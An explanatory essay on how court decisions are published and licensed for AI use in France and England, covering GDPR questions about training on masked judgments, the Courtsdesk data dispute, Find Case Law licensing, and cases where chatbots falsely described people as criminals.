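French politicians have cited AI as a reason both to publish more court documents and to delay publishing them. In early 2025 deputies considered a bill to add judges' preparatory reports and court officials' advisory opinions to the open data. The Assemblée nationale's report on the bill argued that the growth of AI made wider publication imperative. But the committee adopted Latombe's *Amendement n° CL24* (2025), which postponed the bill's effect until 2028, partly because the courts would have to adapt their own AI tools to process the new documents.

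The judges' union USM (2025) objected to the publication of judges' names, calling it an insidious and unjustified pressure on their work, and warned that the full set of decisions lets people build statistical models. The justice minister had already asked Ludet's group in February to reconsider the rules.

The group recommended masking the names of judges, clerks and lawyers, along with company names, all addresses and all place names. It worried about AI systems that match judgments with other sources. The head of the Cour de cassation's commercial chamber had also warned that such systems could map the weaknesses of French companies for foreign competitors.

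The group heard more than 60 people and found little evidence of harm. It found one confirmed incident that came directly from the open data, in which holidaymakers confronted a judge about his decisions. It found no concrete case of misuse against a company, and openly based its proposals on precaution. Precaution makes sense for data that nobody can take back, but it also makes the published decisions less useful. Publishers told the group that without the parties' names they could no longer link the successive decisions in one dispute, and masking company names would make this harder still.

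To make up for the loss, the group proposed a second, paid channel. Legal publishers, software companies and researchers could sign an agreement with the Cour de cassation and receive decisions with fewer details removed. The agreement would limit how they reuse the text and whom they pass it to.

The government put part of this plan into a criminal justice bill in 2026. Article 10 would have masked names in the open data and in the copies that courts give to outsiders. According to an amendment on the Assemblée nationale's website, the Senate kept the protection for judges and clerks but removed it for lawyers. LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026) reported on 3 July that deputies then deleted the whole article because they feared it would harm defendants' rights and make judgments harder to read.

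After the deputies' vote, the two chambers negotiated and the Senate approved a final text on 9 July, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (2026). The final law restored at least one other measure that deputies had deleted, so their vote does not establish what the law provides on judges' names. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 23 July, according to LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026).

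### Is a masked judgment personal data?

Suppose a company in Lyon downloads all of Judilibre to train a general-purpose model. One decision concerns a bus driver, "Mr K", whose employer dismissed him after he had an epileptic seizure at the wheel. The court has masked his name, his town and the bus company, but a local newspaper named him when it reported the accident.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The decision is plainly personal data for the court, which holds the original. Whether it is also personal data for the company depends on a question that the EU's highest court addressed on 4 September 2025.

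The case, EDPS v SRB, began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handled the collapse, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Some of those who commented complained that nobody had told them about this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed, but a lower EU court annulled its decision.

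The ruling made three points, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025):

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, and a regulator need not analyse its content or effects to establish this.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If the masking really prevents a recipient from identifying the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
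- The duty to inform people depends on the position of the body that collects the data, at the time of collection. The SRB therefore had to tell people about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The judges set aside the lower court's ruling and sent the case back. Lawyers call the judges' second point the "relative" approach, and the case note *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB* in the *Global Privacy Law Review* considers it explicitly confirmed. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU bodies, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in identical words.

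This helps the company in Lyon, which has no access to the court's originals, less than it first appears. The GDPR counts all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, taking account of cost, time and technology. A newspaper archive is enough to identify Mr K, and AI agents that search the web have made such matching easy. Ludet's group, writing two months before the ruling, thought that even masked decisions almost always contain personal data. That now seems too sweeping, since some decisions about unpaid bills contain no details to search for.

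However, the company can't easily separate the safe decisions from the others. It would have to try to identify the people in them, and French law permits the reuse of sensitive details in these decisions only if the reuse doesn't enable re-identification. The decisions also normally name the judges, who are therefore identifiable. So the company should treat the whole download as personal data.

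In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, rejected the idea that a finished model is always anonymous because it contains only numbers. A model counts as anonymous if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract training data about a person from it or obtain such data through ordinary questions. The developer has to document why it believes its model meets this standard.

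### Legitimate interests

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. The Cour de cassation publishes decisions as part of a public-interest task that Parliament gave it. A private company can't rely on that basis, and it can't ask Mr K for consent without first working out who he is. Ludet's group therefore expects private reusers to rely on legitimate interests, for which Opinion 28/2024 sets out a three-step test.

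**The interest** must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building an assistant that answers questions about French employment law would qualify, but wanting more data in case it proves useful would not.

**Necessity.** The company must show that training on the data serves this interest and that no less intrusive method would work as well. It would struggle to explain why its assistant needs judges' names. It could more easily justify including Mr K's illness, because a model trained on judgments that omit the illness can't learn when an employer may dismiss a sick driver.

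The interests of the people whose data is used must not outweigh the company's. The European Data Protection Board tells regulators to consider what those people could reasonably expect, given factors such as where the data came from, whether it was public, and whether they know it is online. Safeguards also count, such as replacing identifying details, leaving out risky sources, and allowing time between collection and training for people to object.

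The company has a reasonable case for using masked decisions. The courts have already removed the names, the state wants people to reuse the texts, and the company has no interest in Mr K himself. Its case is weaker if it uses an unmasked copy from another website.

### Health and criminal records

The GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies, even when there is a legal basis for it. One exception covers information that a person has clearly made public, but Mr K did not publish the fact that he had epilepsy. He told a court about it because he wanted his job back. Data on criminal convictions can be used only under official control or where a specific law allows it and provides safeguards.

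The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 offers little guidance on sensitive data in court decisions because it expressly excludes such data from its analysis. It does cite earlier case law under which one sensitive item can bring a whole collection under the prohibition on processing sensitive data, if the developer collects the items together and can't separate them. That rule would cover almost any large set of judgments.

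France has solved much of the problem with an exception in its data protection act. People may reuse the sensitive and criminal data in published court decisions, provided that the reuse has neither the purpose nor the effect of enabling re-identification. The exception is generous to developers and sensible, since employment and criminal law would be very hard to study without it.

It covers only decisions released under the open data law, so it gives the company no right to train on the newspaper's report of Mr K's seizure. Because of the word "effect", Mr K could also argue that the condition had not been met if the finished model helped a stranger connect him with the masked judgment. No court appears to have decided such a case.

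### Purpose limitation and the right to object

The GDPR also forbids reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one they were collected for. When the law does not settle whether the purposes are compatible, the answer depends on how closely they are linked, the setting in which the data were collected, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist.

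Mr K's data was used first to decide his claim and then to inform the public about the law. Legislators in 2016 also wanted to encourage innovation, so a tool for employment lawyers fits their purpose well. A general-purpose model that also writes advertisements and computer code is further from that purpose. However, such a model arguably uses the judgment only as an example of French legal writing, which hardly affects Mr K. Opinion 28/2024 does not settle the question, because the Board also left out compatibility of purposes.

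People can object when a company relies on legitimate interests. They must give reasons specific to their own situation, and the company then has to stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. Mr K, for example, could explain that his new employer doesn't know about his epilepsy.

For that, he would need to know that the company exists and that his judgment is in its files. The company can't write to him. It could announce its plans on its website, but a bus driver is unlikely to read an AI developer's website. If he does find out, he has to identify himself as the driver in the judgment, which gives the company the link that the court removed. He also has to do it before training starts, while the company can still leave the judgment out.

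A shared list of objections would work better. The Cour de cassation already receives requests for extra masking, and it could publish the numbers of the affected decisions so that developers could replace their copies. The list would have to be long and include decoys, or it would point curious readers to the most sensitive cases.

### The Cologne decision on Meta

On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne considered many of these questions when it refused to stop Meta from training AI models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. A German consumer organisation had asked the court to intervene a few days before the training was due to start.

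They accepted that training AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective alternative, because nobody can fully anonymise such large amounts of text. When balancing the interests, they gave weight to Meta's safeguards and to how search engines could already find the posts. Meta had notified users in its apps, offered a form for objecting, and removed some direct identifiers. Users could also make their posts private.

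The most debatable part of the decision concerns sensitive information that someone posted about another person, such as a photograph of a sick friend. The judges held that the ban on using such data would take effect only once the friend asked Meta to remove it. They adapted this idea from rulings on search engines, which can't check every page in advance. The solution is practical, but the friend can't inspect a training set the way people can search for their own name to see what a search engine shows.

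This was an urgent procedure, in which a court examines the facts only briefly, and the decision does not bind French judges. The relevant facts also differ between court judgments and posts.

| | Public posts on Facebook or Instagram | French court decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the text public | Usually the user | The court |
| Could the person have avoided it? | Yes, by keeping the post private | Often only by giving up a claim, and a defendant not even then |
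| Notice of training | Messages from Meta | None from most developers |
| Way to object | A form in the user's account | A letter to a developer the person may never have heard of |
| Names | Often linked to an account | Masked for private people |

Most of these differences count against the developer. Masking counts in its favour, and so does the public's interest in understanding the law, which is much stronger than its interest in holiday photographs. A French court could therefore reach the same result as the Cologne court, but it would need different reasons, since it could not argue that Mr K should have changed his privacy settings.

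### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two regulations under the name Digital Omnibus, and people often confuse them. The first, which amends the EU's AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It did not change the GDPR's definition of personal data or the three-step test for legitimate interests.

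The second proposal would amend the GDPR itself, and it does not appear to have become law. As the Commission drafted it, it would:

- write a version of the relative approach into the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person;
- confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, subject to the usual balance, and give people an unconditional right to object;
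- allow sensitive data to remain in AI training sets when a developer has tried to avoid them and removing them would take disproportionate effort.

In February 2026 Europe's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the new definition, which they thought went well beyond the case law.

The proposal would change less for the company in Lyon than its supporters or critics might expect. Mr K would still be identifiable through the newspaper, so the GDPR would still apply to his judgment under the new definition. France already has an exception for sensitive data in court decisions. The unconditional right to object would help Mr K most, because he could use it without explaining his illness, but he would still have to find the company first.

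### Should developers mine judgments?

The best argument for text mining is that it makes legal knowledge less unequal. A large insurer has thousands of its own old cases, while a tenant's lawyer in a small town has a few dozen. When everyone can search lower court decisions, both can see what judges usually award. The French economy ministry's enterprise department gave Ludet's group the example of Jimini, a start-up whose AI tools rely on the open decisions and are supposed to save lawyers 7 to 11 hours of repetitive work a week. In its report, the group cites no study for that figure and concedes that nobody has properly measured the effects of the open data. The Cour de cassation has its own reason to support publication, because it wants to see where lower courts apply the same law differently.

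Restricting the data could also favour wealthy companies. In *Amendement n° 26*, one of the successful amendments against masking judges' names, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) argued that these companies would rebuild the missing information in private databases, while citizens and independent researchers would not have it. In *Amendement n° 6*, Houlié (2026) added that masking would make case law harder to analyse.

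The people who appear in the judgments bear the risk of exposure and rarely share in the profits. Judges fear that litigants will shop for a favourable court, or that a judge who departs from the statistical average will feel pressure to conform. The second fear deserves more attention than it gets, because a judge can feel that pressure even if nobody publishes a ranking of judges.

Both sides appeal to the principle that French judges rule in the name of the people. Ludet's group concluded from it that a judge's name matters little once a trial is over. Other deputies, in an amendment on the Assemblée nationale's website, concluded that someone who exercises the people's power must do it openly. The deputies have the better argument about accountability, but names in a database do little to provide it when the law forbids anyone to analyse them. Publishers told Ludet's group that they would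 lose nothing if the names were removed.

Masking their names would not make judges much safer. Ludet's group found that threats usually come during a trial, when everyone in the courtroom knows who the judge is. Litigants have a stronger claim to protection, since many of them had no real choice about going to court. Yet the political fight of 2025 and 2026 was mostly about judges.

The proposed paid channel could help litigants if it let the Cour de cassation remove more details from the free version and provide them under contract to people who need them. Researchers already have similar access through extracts masked to suit a particular project. But Ludet's group left the contract terms to later negotiations and did not propose a specific rule on training general-purpose models. Anyone could still download the free version and train on it.

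## Two British arrangements for court data: Courtsdesk and Find Case Law

A paid channel like the one proposed in France would protect people only as well as its contract terms, and England and Wales already have experience with such terms. Courts there normally name the parties, so protection depends more on controlling who uses the text and how than on masking it. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, supplied criminal court data to the company Courtsdesk under a private agreement. HMCTS stopped in November 2025, after learning that Courtsdesk had let an AI firm process some of the data. The National Archives publishes judgments on the Find Case Law website and offers a standard licence to anyone who wants to analyse them by computer.

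### A search service for court reporters

Magistrates' courts, where almost all criminal cases in England and Wales begin, produce lists of upcoming hearings and registers of the results. These records can reveal more about people than a published judgment does. According to Jaffa Law's *Courtsdesk and Data Protection* (2026), court lists include the names, birth dates and addresses of defendants, victims and witnesses. They name children and victims of sexual offences, and often describe the abuse in explicit detail. HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) trusts accredited journalists with the lists because journalists know the rules on what they may report.

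Enda Leahy, a former deputy editor of The Irish Mail on Sunday according to The Journal, founded Courtsdesk. In 2020 the company agreed with HMCTS to run a pilot that turned the lists and registers into a searchable service for the press. Parsonson complains in *What are they trying to hide?* (2026) that without it, outsiders can't search criminal cases by keyword or even by a defendant's name. *The Times* used the service to show that the authorities had failed for months to tag violent criminals properly. The chair of the House of Commons Justice Committee noted in a letter that the Ministry of Justice itself had found the pilot successful (Justice Committee, *Courtsdesk*, 2026).

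Courtsdesk sent HMCTS its report on the pilot in September 2024, and about ten months later the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, approved a formal agreement. HMCTS then asked for technical and data protection documents so that it could draft a licence. But on 19 November 2025 it told Courtsdesk that it would stop supplying data and that the company must delete all the data it held, according to Leahy's *Between a Rock and a Hard Case* (2026). The government later moved the deletion deadline from 19 December 2025 to 9 February 2026 but refused to reverse the decision.

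### What the AI company received

According to Hansard, Sackman told the Commons on 10 February that Courtsdesk had shared at least 700 individual cases with an AI company. She said the material potentially included the addresses and birth dates of defendants and victims. In a written answer on 27 February, *Law Reporting*, Sackman (2026) stated that it did include full names, addresses and birth dates. Courtsdesk had agreed not to give the data to another company without notifying HMCTS or getting its authorisation.

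Leahy replied that Courtsdesk had hired the firm "to test an idea", which Parsonson reports was to remove unnecessary information about victims from the records. In remarks that a reader quoted under Slashdot's *UK Orders Deletion of Country's Largest Court Reporting Archive*, Leahy said the firm's terms barred it from sharing the data, using it for anything except serving Courtsdesk, or training any AI model. According to Hansard's *Court Reporting Data* (2026), a member of the House of Lords said that security-cleared engineers had built the test in an encrypted environment that permanently deleted its contents every 24 hours.

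Sackman told MPs that the firm would do "who knows what" with the data, but she did not allege that it had trained a model. Her worry was reasonable, since the ministry had not seen the firm's contract. The published record supports the narrower conclusion that a contractor processed details from at least 700 cases while testing a feature for Courtsdesk. No independent party appears to have published a check of the test environment, so the assurances about deletion and training come only from the company.

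The two sides also disagreed about whether this counted as sharing. Lord Keen, a Conservative peer, argued that the firm was not a "third party" under the GDPR, whose definition excludes processors (companies that handle data on someone else's behalf). This is a good point about data protection law, but it doesn't address the government's complaint, because Courtsdesk's agreement covered passing data to another company, and a contractor is another company. Leahy maintains that Courtsdesk never broke the agreement. Sackman told MPs that the company had admitted a breach, but one MP replied that Courtsdesk had assured him it had not.

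Courtsdesk asked for the incident to be referred to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, according to Legal Cheek's *Blow for open justice* (2026). The ministry's data protection officer advised that it did not meet the threshold for referral, although Sackman asked for a second look. The ministry's position was at least consistent, since a company can break an agreement without putting anyone at much risk. But if the risk was too low to report, it is hard to justify ordering the company to delete its whole archive because of that incident alone.

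### The six-month limit

The government's better argument for deletion was the agreement's time limit. In a second written answer, Sackman said that Courtsdesk had agreed to keep court data for no more than six months. By Leahy's own count, the company held 4.8 million records going back to 2020.

HMCTS asks news organisations to observe a similar limit. Under its protocol with the media, which is guidance and not law, they should destroy lists and registers within six months, or later if their lawyers or insurers recommend it. Jaffa Law points out that most court cases now take years to conclude, and that a reporter may need an old list to defend a story against a legal claim.

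It is odd that the limit became important so late. Anyone who used Courtsdesk could see that it held old cases, and historical search was one of its attractions. Leahy says HMCTS approved the service's continuation in writing dozens of times after the original pilot agreement expired. Sackman mentions only the unauthorised sharing when explaining why HMCTS stopped supplying the data.

The expiry caused a further problem when Courtsdesk prepared to challenge the decision in court. According to Leahy, the government's lawyers replied that the company had no contract or licence, even though the notice to stop had cited breaches of the agreement. In the Lords, the justice minister Baroness Levitt said there had been a licensing agreement but no contract. Sackman called the original agreement "too informal, too baggy and too loose". Leahy's lawyers thought the company had a credible case but estimated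 that pursuing it could cost up to £150,000, and Courtsdesk gave up.

### Gaps in the lists and risks to the people in them

Most of the figures in the debate came from Courtsdesk. According to *Court data deletion order raises governance questions for insurers* (Garlick, 2026), Courtsdesk said that more than 1,500 journalists from 39 organisations had used the service, that 1.6 million criminal hearings had gone ahead without advance notice to the press, and that official listings were accurate on only 4.2 percent of sitting days. Sackman gave no competing figure for accuracy, but said that journalists could still get the information from HMCTS as they had before 2020.

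The Conservative MP Katie Lam misstated the 4.2 percent figure when she told the Commons that only 4.2 percent of *cases* were listed accurately, so that 24 of every 25 were wrong. A court can have few days with fully accurate lists even if most of its entries are correct. If a court lists 100 cases a day and each entry has a 3 percent chance of an error, the whole list will be accurate on only about 5 percent of days, although 97 percent of entries are correct. The 1.6 million hearings without notice are stronger evidence of a serious problem, if the company counted them correctly.

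Parsonson describes how difficult the official route can be. After the *Daily Mail* reported that the MP James McMurdock had been to prison for assaulting a former girlfriend, Parsonson asked for the findings in the case. Getting a 50-word statement took five months and the help of the legal team of *The Times* and an outside barrister.

The 700 cases are the main support for the government's position. They are a tiny part of the archive, but each may involve several people, and the details were of a kind that could help a violent man find a victim's home. The archive itself also posed a risk, because a searchable history of minor prosecutions removes the practical obscurity that lets people move on from an old conviction.

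But the archive also protected some of the people in it. Leahy says it recorded 261,525 cases with reporting restrictions, which are orders that limit what the press may publish. Courts often don't repeat these orders in later listings. Deleting the archive would have made it more likely that a reporter who saw only this week's list would name somebody whom a judge last year ordered the press not to name.

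### A reprieve and a new licence

On 18 February 2026, the day before Courtsdesk planned to delete the archive, government lawyers asked it to wait and invited it to discuss a new licence. Wiggin's *Open Justice* describes this as a withdrawal of the deletion demand. Sackman met Leahy and said the service might return if Courtsdesk could show that it would comply with data protection requirements. The archive survived, but at the end of August Parsonson wrote that journalists still had no access and the licensing issues were still unresolved.

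On 11 February Levitt told the Lords that "only journalists" should have the fuller information about charges, outcomes and sentences. A week later, the Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Third Party Courts Data Licence* (2026) invited legal technology firms, publishers and data analytics companies to discuss a licence that would eventually cover hearing lists and registers of criminal outcomes. So the ministry objected less to commercial or automated use than to use it had not approved. That position is defensible, but it is narrower than the argument ministers had made in Parliament.

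The new licence opened for applications on 15 July. HMCTS (2026) requires a licence for computational analysis, meaning processing data in bulk at a scale that needs a machine. Applicants must submit a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to the people in the data, and a panel decides whether to approve the application. The licence is free, and HMCTS may grant several, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of Sackman's July letter to the Justice Committee.

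The licence comes in two versions, according to the Law Gazette. A three-year licence allows commercial products. A one-year experimental licence allows tests, but the holder may not release the result to customers or the public. Proposals for high-risk uses, such as fully automated legal advice, profiling judges, or influencing someone's decision about whether to go to court, can get only the experimental licence. A general-purpose chatbot will answer legal questions from anyone, so a developer that wanted to train one on court lists would probably not get permission to release it.

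### Free to read, but not to mine

HMCTS modelled its scheme on the one for Find Case Law. Under the Open Justice Licence, anyone can read, quote and republish the judgments on that site, even commercially. The National Archives' *When you need permission* says that a separate licence is required to search the judgments programmatically in bulk to identify, extract or enrich their contents, and lists "machine learning or AI training on judgment datasets" among its examples. The free licence therefore does not cover a developer that copies the whole site into a pretraining corpus without asking. The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0* also excludes indexing by search engines.

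Applying for a licence is free. According to The National Archives' *How to get permission*, the form has 29 questions, including one on whether the applicant will let others scrutinise its methods. Successful applicants normally get a five-year "transactional" licence. Those whose use is high-risk but still compatible with the ministry's principles get a one-year research and development licence.

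The template in The National Archives' *Re-use of Court Judgments and Tribunal Decisions* (2024) contains much stricter conditions than an ordinary open licence. A licensee must:

- use the current version of each judgment, and remove any that the courts withdraw or replace;
- obey judges' orders that restrict the use of personal data;
- stop search engines and other companies' crawlers from copying the judgments from its site;
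- make clear that the collection shows only part of the courts' work;
- ensure that its algorithms are "free from bias".

The rule on crawlers is especially useful because it addresses the problem in the invented *Dorn* case, where Common Crawl copied an uncorrected judgment from a commercial legal site. The rule on bias is much less useful, because the template does not define bias and no developer can honestly promise that an algorithm has none.

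This licence, like those for parliamentary debates, excludes personal data. John Sheridan of the National Archives told the Law Gazette that reusers must find their own legal basis for processing such data.

### Who has a licence

According to The National Archives' *Find case law licenses*, by April 2025 it had granted 34 transactional and 6 research licences and refused one application, an approval rate of 98 percent. The rate may be high because the form discourages unsuitable applicants or because the scrutiny is light, but the numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

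The licensees include LexisNexis, the universities of Oxford and Edinburgh, and many small legal technology companies. The published names do not include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. Several licensees planned to look up relevant judgments and give them to an existing model, without training one. But the company Naic wanted to train or fine-tune a large language model on selected legal texts, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya planned to train a small model and release it for anyone to use. The National Archives therefore permits AI training in some cases and, judging by these statements, has no separate rule for general-purpose models.

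The National Archives refused an application for a tool that would tell the public whether a named person had a record of serious crime. Its *Transactional and R&D licences* gives the reasons. Such a tool could undermine the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act, under which people need not disclose many old convictions. The judgments on the site are incomplete, so a "no" from the tool would be weak evidence that the person had no such record. The tool could also be wrong, and the National Archives had no way to get the algorithm independently assured.

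This was surely the right decision, but the same reasoning is difficult to apply consistently. Liga Zakon, a licensee, said that users of its product would be able to see when the same individual appears in different rulings, which would give an employer much of the information in a criminal record check. The problem is sharper with a general-purpose model trained on the judgments, because anyone could ask it whether a neighbour has a conviction and get an incomplete or invented answer, even though the developer had never proposed such a tool. The licence covers analysis only for a stated purpose, which a model usable for almost anything does not have.

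### Other European models

*Licensing of Reuse of Judgments* (Baste, Esayas and Langford, 2024), a study for the Council of Europe, compares England and Wales with France, Estonia, Finland and Norway. It covers whether each country requires a licence, whether users need approval, the terms of reuse, and any technical limits. Some countries hardly regulate reuse, while others set conditions on privacy and responsible AI, or use approvals and technical restrictions to control bulk access.

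Find Case Law is towards the strict end because it requires prior approval and sets conditions on how the analysis works. The Creative Commons Attribution licence, the most used open data licence in Europe according to figures cited by Baste and colleagues, requires little more than crediting the source and noting any changes. France requires no individual approval, but its courts mask litigants' names before release, so people keep some protection even if copies spread beyond the courts' control. An unmasked English judgment keeps its full value to lawyers, but a copy used in breach of the licence still includes the names.

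Baste and colleagues recommend European model licences, which would help developers who use judgments from several countries, but they deliberately left out the terms private companies set for their customers. Those terms matter a great deal for AI, because a court's data may pass through a publisher and a dataset compiler before anyone trains a model on it.

### What each control can do

The Courtsdesk agreement and the Find Case Law licence differ less in law than in how the public body used them. Levitt described the Courtsdesk agreement as a licensing agreement too, but it was a private deal with one company, whereas the Find Case Law licence has standard terms that anyone can read and apply for.

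| | Courtsdesk agreement | Find Case Law licence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Magistrates' lists and registers, parts of which only journalists may have | Judgments that anyone can read online |
| Purpose | To supply journalists | Whatever purpose the National Archives approves |
| Passing data on | Only after notifying HMCTS or getting its authorisation | Publication for the approved purpose, but no sub-licensing without consent |
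| Time limit | Six months for each item | Five years, with prompt removal of withdrawn judgments |
| Response to a breach | HMCTS stopped the supply and demanded deletion | Termination, then return or erasure of all copies, with a certificate |

Neither arrangement seems to have involved much checking. HMCTS learned about the AI test from Courtsdesk while negotiating the new licence, and a less forthcoming company might not have mentioned it. When asked how it monitors compliance, the National Archives said that it tracks when licences expire and emails licensees about judgments that courts have taken down, but it mentioned no inspections. It would have even less chance of catching a developer that never applied for a licence, since other websites carry many of the same judgments and it is seldom possible to tell from a model's output which copy it was trained on.

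Once HMCTS found a problem, it had more power than the National Archives would have, because a service that depends on daily court lists loses much of its value when they stop. The National Archives can terminate a licence, but the judgments remain on its public website. The archive's strongest sanction is probably the threat to a company's reputation, which matters to LexisNexis but hardly at all to an anonymous scraper.

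Both controls are weakest once the data has been passed on. HMCTS ordered Courtsdesk to delete 4.8 million records, but that would not have removed any copy of the 700 cases that the AI firm still held. The rule against training on those cases was in the firm's contract with Courtsdesk, which only Courtsdesk could readily enforce. If the firm had broken the rule, HMCTS would have had no agreement of its own to rely on, and it had just cut off Courtsdesk.

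The Find Case Law template at least requires proof of erasure, but this covers copies of the judgments, and the template does not specify whether a model trained on them counts as a copy. A licensee could delete every file, sign the certificate and keep using the model. If a court later withdrew a judgment because it named a child, the licensee would have to remove the text from its database, but the template does not require it to retrain the model or test whether the model can still produce the name. The National Archives could add both duties before it licenses another training project, but it could not easily enforce them against Mishcon de Reya's planned model once other people had downloaded it.

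## False convictions, sealed cases and records corrected after training

A licence can require a company to delete a withdrawn judgment, but it doesn't control what a chatbot outputs about the people named in it. Chatbots have described innocent people as criminals, and they can also repeat a real conviction that a court has since erased. How much a person can do about such an answer depends a lot on where it came from.

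### Two men without convictions

Martin Bernklau spent decades reporting on trials in Tübingen, in southern Germany. In 2024 he entered his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to see how it would describe his articles. It described him as a child abuser who had confessed, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a man who cheated widows, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. It also gave his address, his phone number and directions to his home. The crimes came from cases he had covered, in which other people were the defendants.

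Bernklau filed a criminal complaint. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to bring charges because no real person had written the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. The answers disappeared after the Bavarian data protection authority contacted Microsoft. They were back three days later, according to a television report on the video platform alugha. Bernklau hired a lawyer, but his attempt at legal action initially failed, according to Ibrahim (2026), *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*. No later ruling in his favour appears to have been published.

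Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer stated that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had accused him of a crime. But Holmen does come from Trondheim, where the answer placed the murders, and has three sons. The age gap between the sons was also close to the real one, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025). The Austrian privacy group filed it for him with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025.

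noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the answer, adjust the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen, and pay a fine. OpenAI told the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. noyb accepts that newer versions, which can search the web, may be less likely to repeat it. The Irish Data Protection Commission took over the case in June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing.

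### Where the answers came from

The two cases probably had different causes, although both are easily labelled "hallucinations". The table compares them with an accurate answer about an old conviction.

| Answer | Likely origin | Could someone fix it by correcting the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Bernklau is a child abuser | Articles that put his name near other people's crimes | No, because the articles may all be accurate |
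| Holmen murdered his sons | No known source for the crime | No, because there is nothing to correct |
| A man has a conviction that a court has since erased | An accurate report or court record | Yes, for a chatbot that looks up the page, but not for a trained model |

Bernklau suspected that the chatbot had confused him with the people he wrote about. This is the most plausible explanation, though nobody outside Microsoft has been able to check it. Copilot combined web search with an OpenAI model, so the confusion could have arisen while it was processing search results rather than during training. The sources it cited don't help explain the error, since they included videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem, and only one of the linked videos was Bernklau's.

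There is no evidence that court records caused the error. German courts mask defendants' names before publishing judgments and have no reason to mention a reporter in the public gallery. A newspaper article, however, prints the reporter's name next to the description of the crime.

Holmen's case is more puzzling. noyb could not establish why ChatGPT had invented the story, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. The correct details suggest that the model had picked up something about him. Only about 4 percent of Norwegians live in Trondheim, so guessing his hometown alone would have been fairly lucky, even if models guess big cities more often than small ones. But all of these details could have come from a social media profile, and no court record could be the source of the murders because they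 never happened.

Web search can help in cases like these. When The Decoder's writer later asked Copilot about Bernklau, it drew on a broadcaster's report and answered that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal. The answer was accurate, but it still put his name beside the accusations, and it depended on news coverage that most people in his position can't count on.

### When a court erases a true conviction

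Suppose that in 2013 an American state court convicts Luis Ortega, aged 19, of stealing a car. The local newspaper reports the conviction, and a commercial website copies the court's docket. A web crawl collects both pages in 2019, and a developer trains a model on them in 2024. In 2025, after Ortega has stayed out of trouble for more than a decade, a judge expunges the conviction.

Sealing a record closes it to the public, but the court keeps it and some officials may still see it. Expungement goes further, because officials destroy the record or treat the conviction as if it had never happened, depending on the state. Ortega may then usually answer "no" when an employer asks whether he has a conviction. States use the two words inconsistently, so an "expunged" record in one state may be no better hidden than a "sealed" one in another.

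A sealing order typically binds the court, the police, the prosecutor and the state's criminal records office, but not newspapers that reported the case. A federal appeals court explained why in *Martin v. Hearst Corporation* in 2015. Connecticut police had arrested Lorraine Martin on drug charges, local papers reported the arrest, and prosecutors later dropped the case. State law then deemed her never to have been arrested. She sued the publishers, arguing that the stories they had left online were now false. The court disagreed because the law governed her legal status and could not change what had happened.

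Federal law requires companies that sell background checks to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and Ortega can dispute an entry. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't normally sell reports on job applicants, so it probably owes him no such duty. It would also have a good defense to a defamation claim, since he was convicted.

Even a developer that wanted to respect an expungement order would have trouble finding out about it, because the court sends the order only to the agencies named in it, not to everyone who has copied the docket. A public list of expunged cases would draw attention to them, just as a list of objections to French judgments would. If courts instead published only the records that remain valid and asked developers to drop everything else, anyone who had kept last year's file could compare it with this year's and see which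 names had been removed.

So Ortega's conviction may be easier to find through a model than through the court that convicted him. The model might not reproduce it, though, because memorization depends largely on how often a text is repeated in the training data, and a minor theft rarely attracts much coverage. The risk is greater for someone whose case made national news before a court overturned the verdict.

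### Leaving the record out of the next model

The simplest remedy is to remove Ortega's record before training the next model. It is also the most reliable, because a model can't memorize a page it never trained on. O'Brien and colleagues found something similar in 2025 when they filtered texts about biological weapons out of a training corpus. The resulting models still lacked knowledge of the subject after a great deal of further training meant to teach it.

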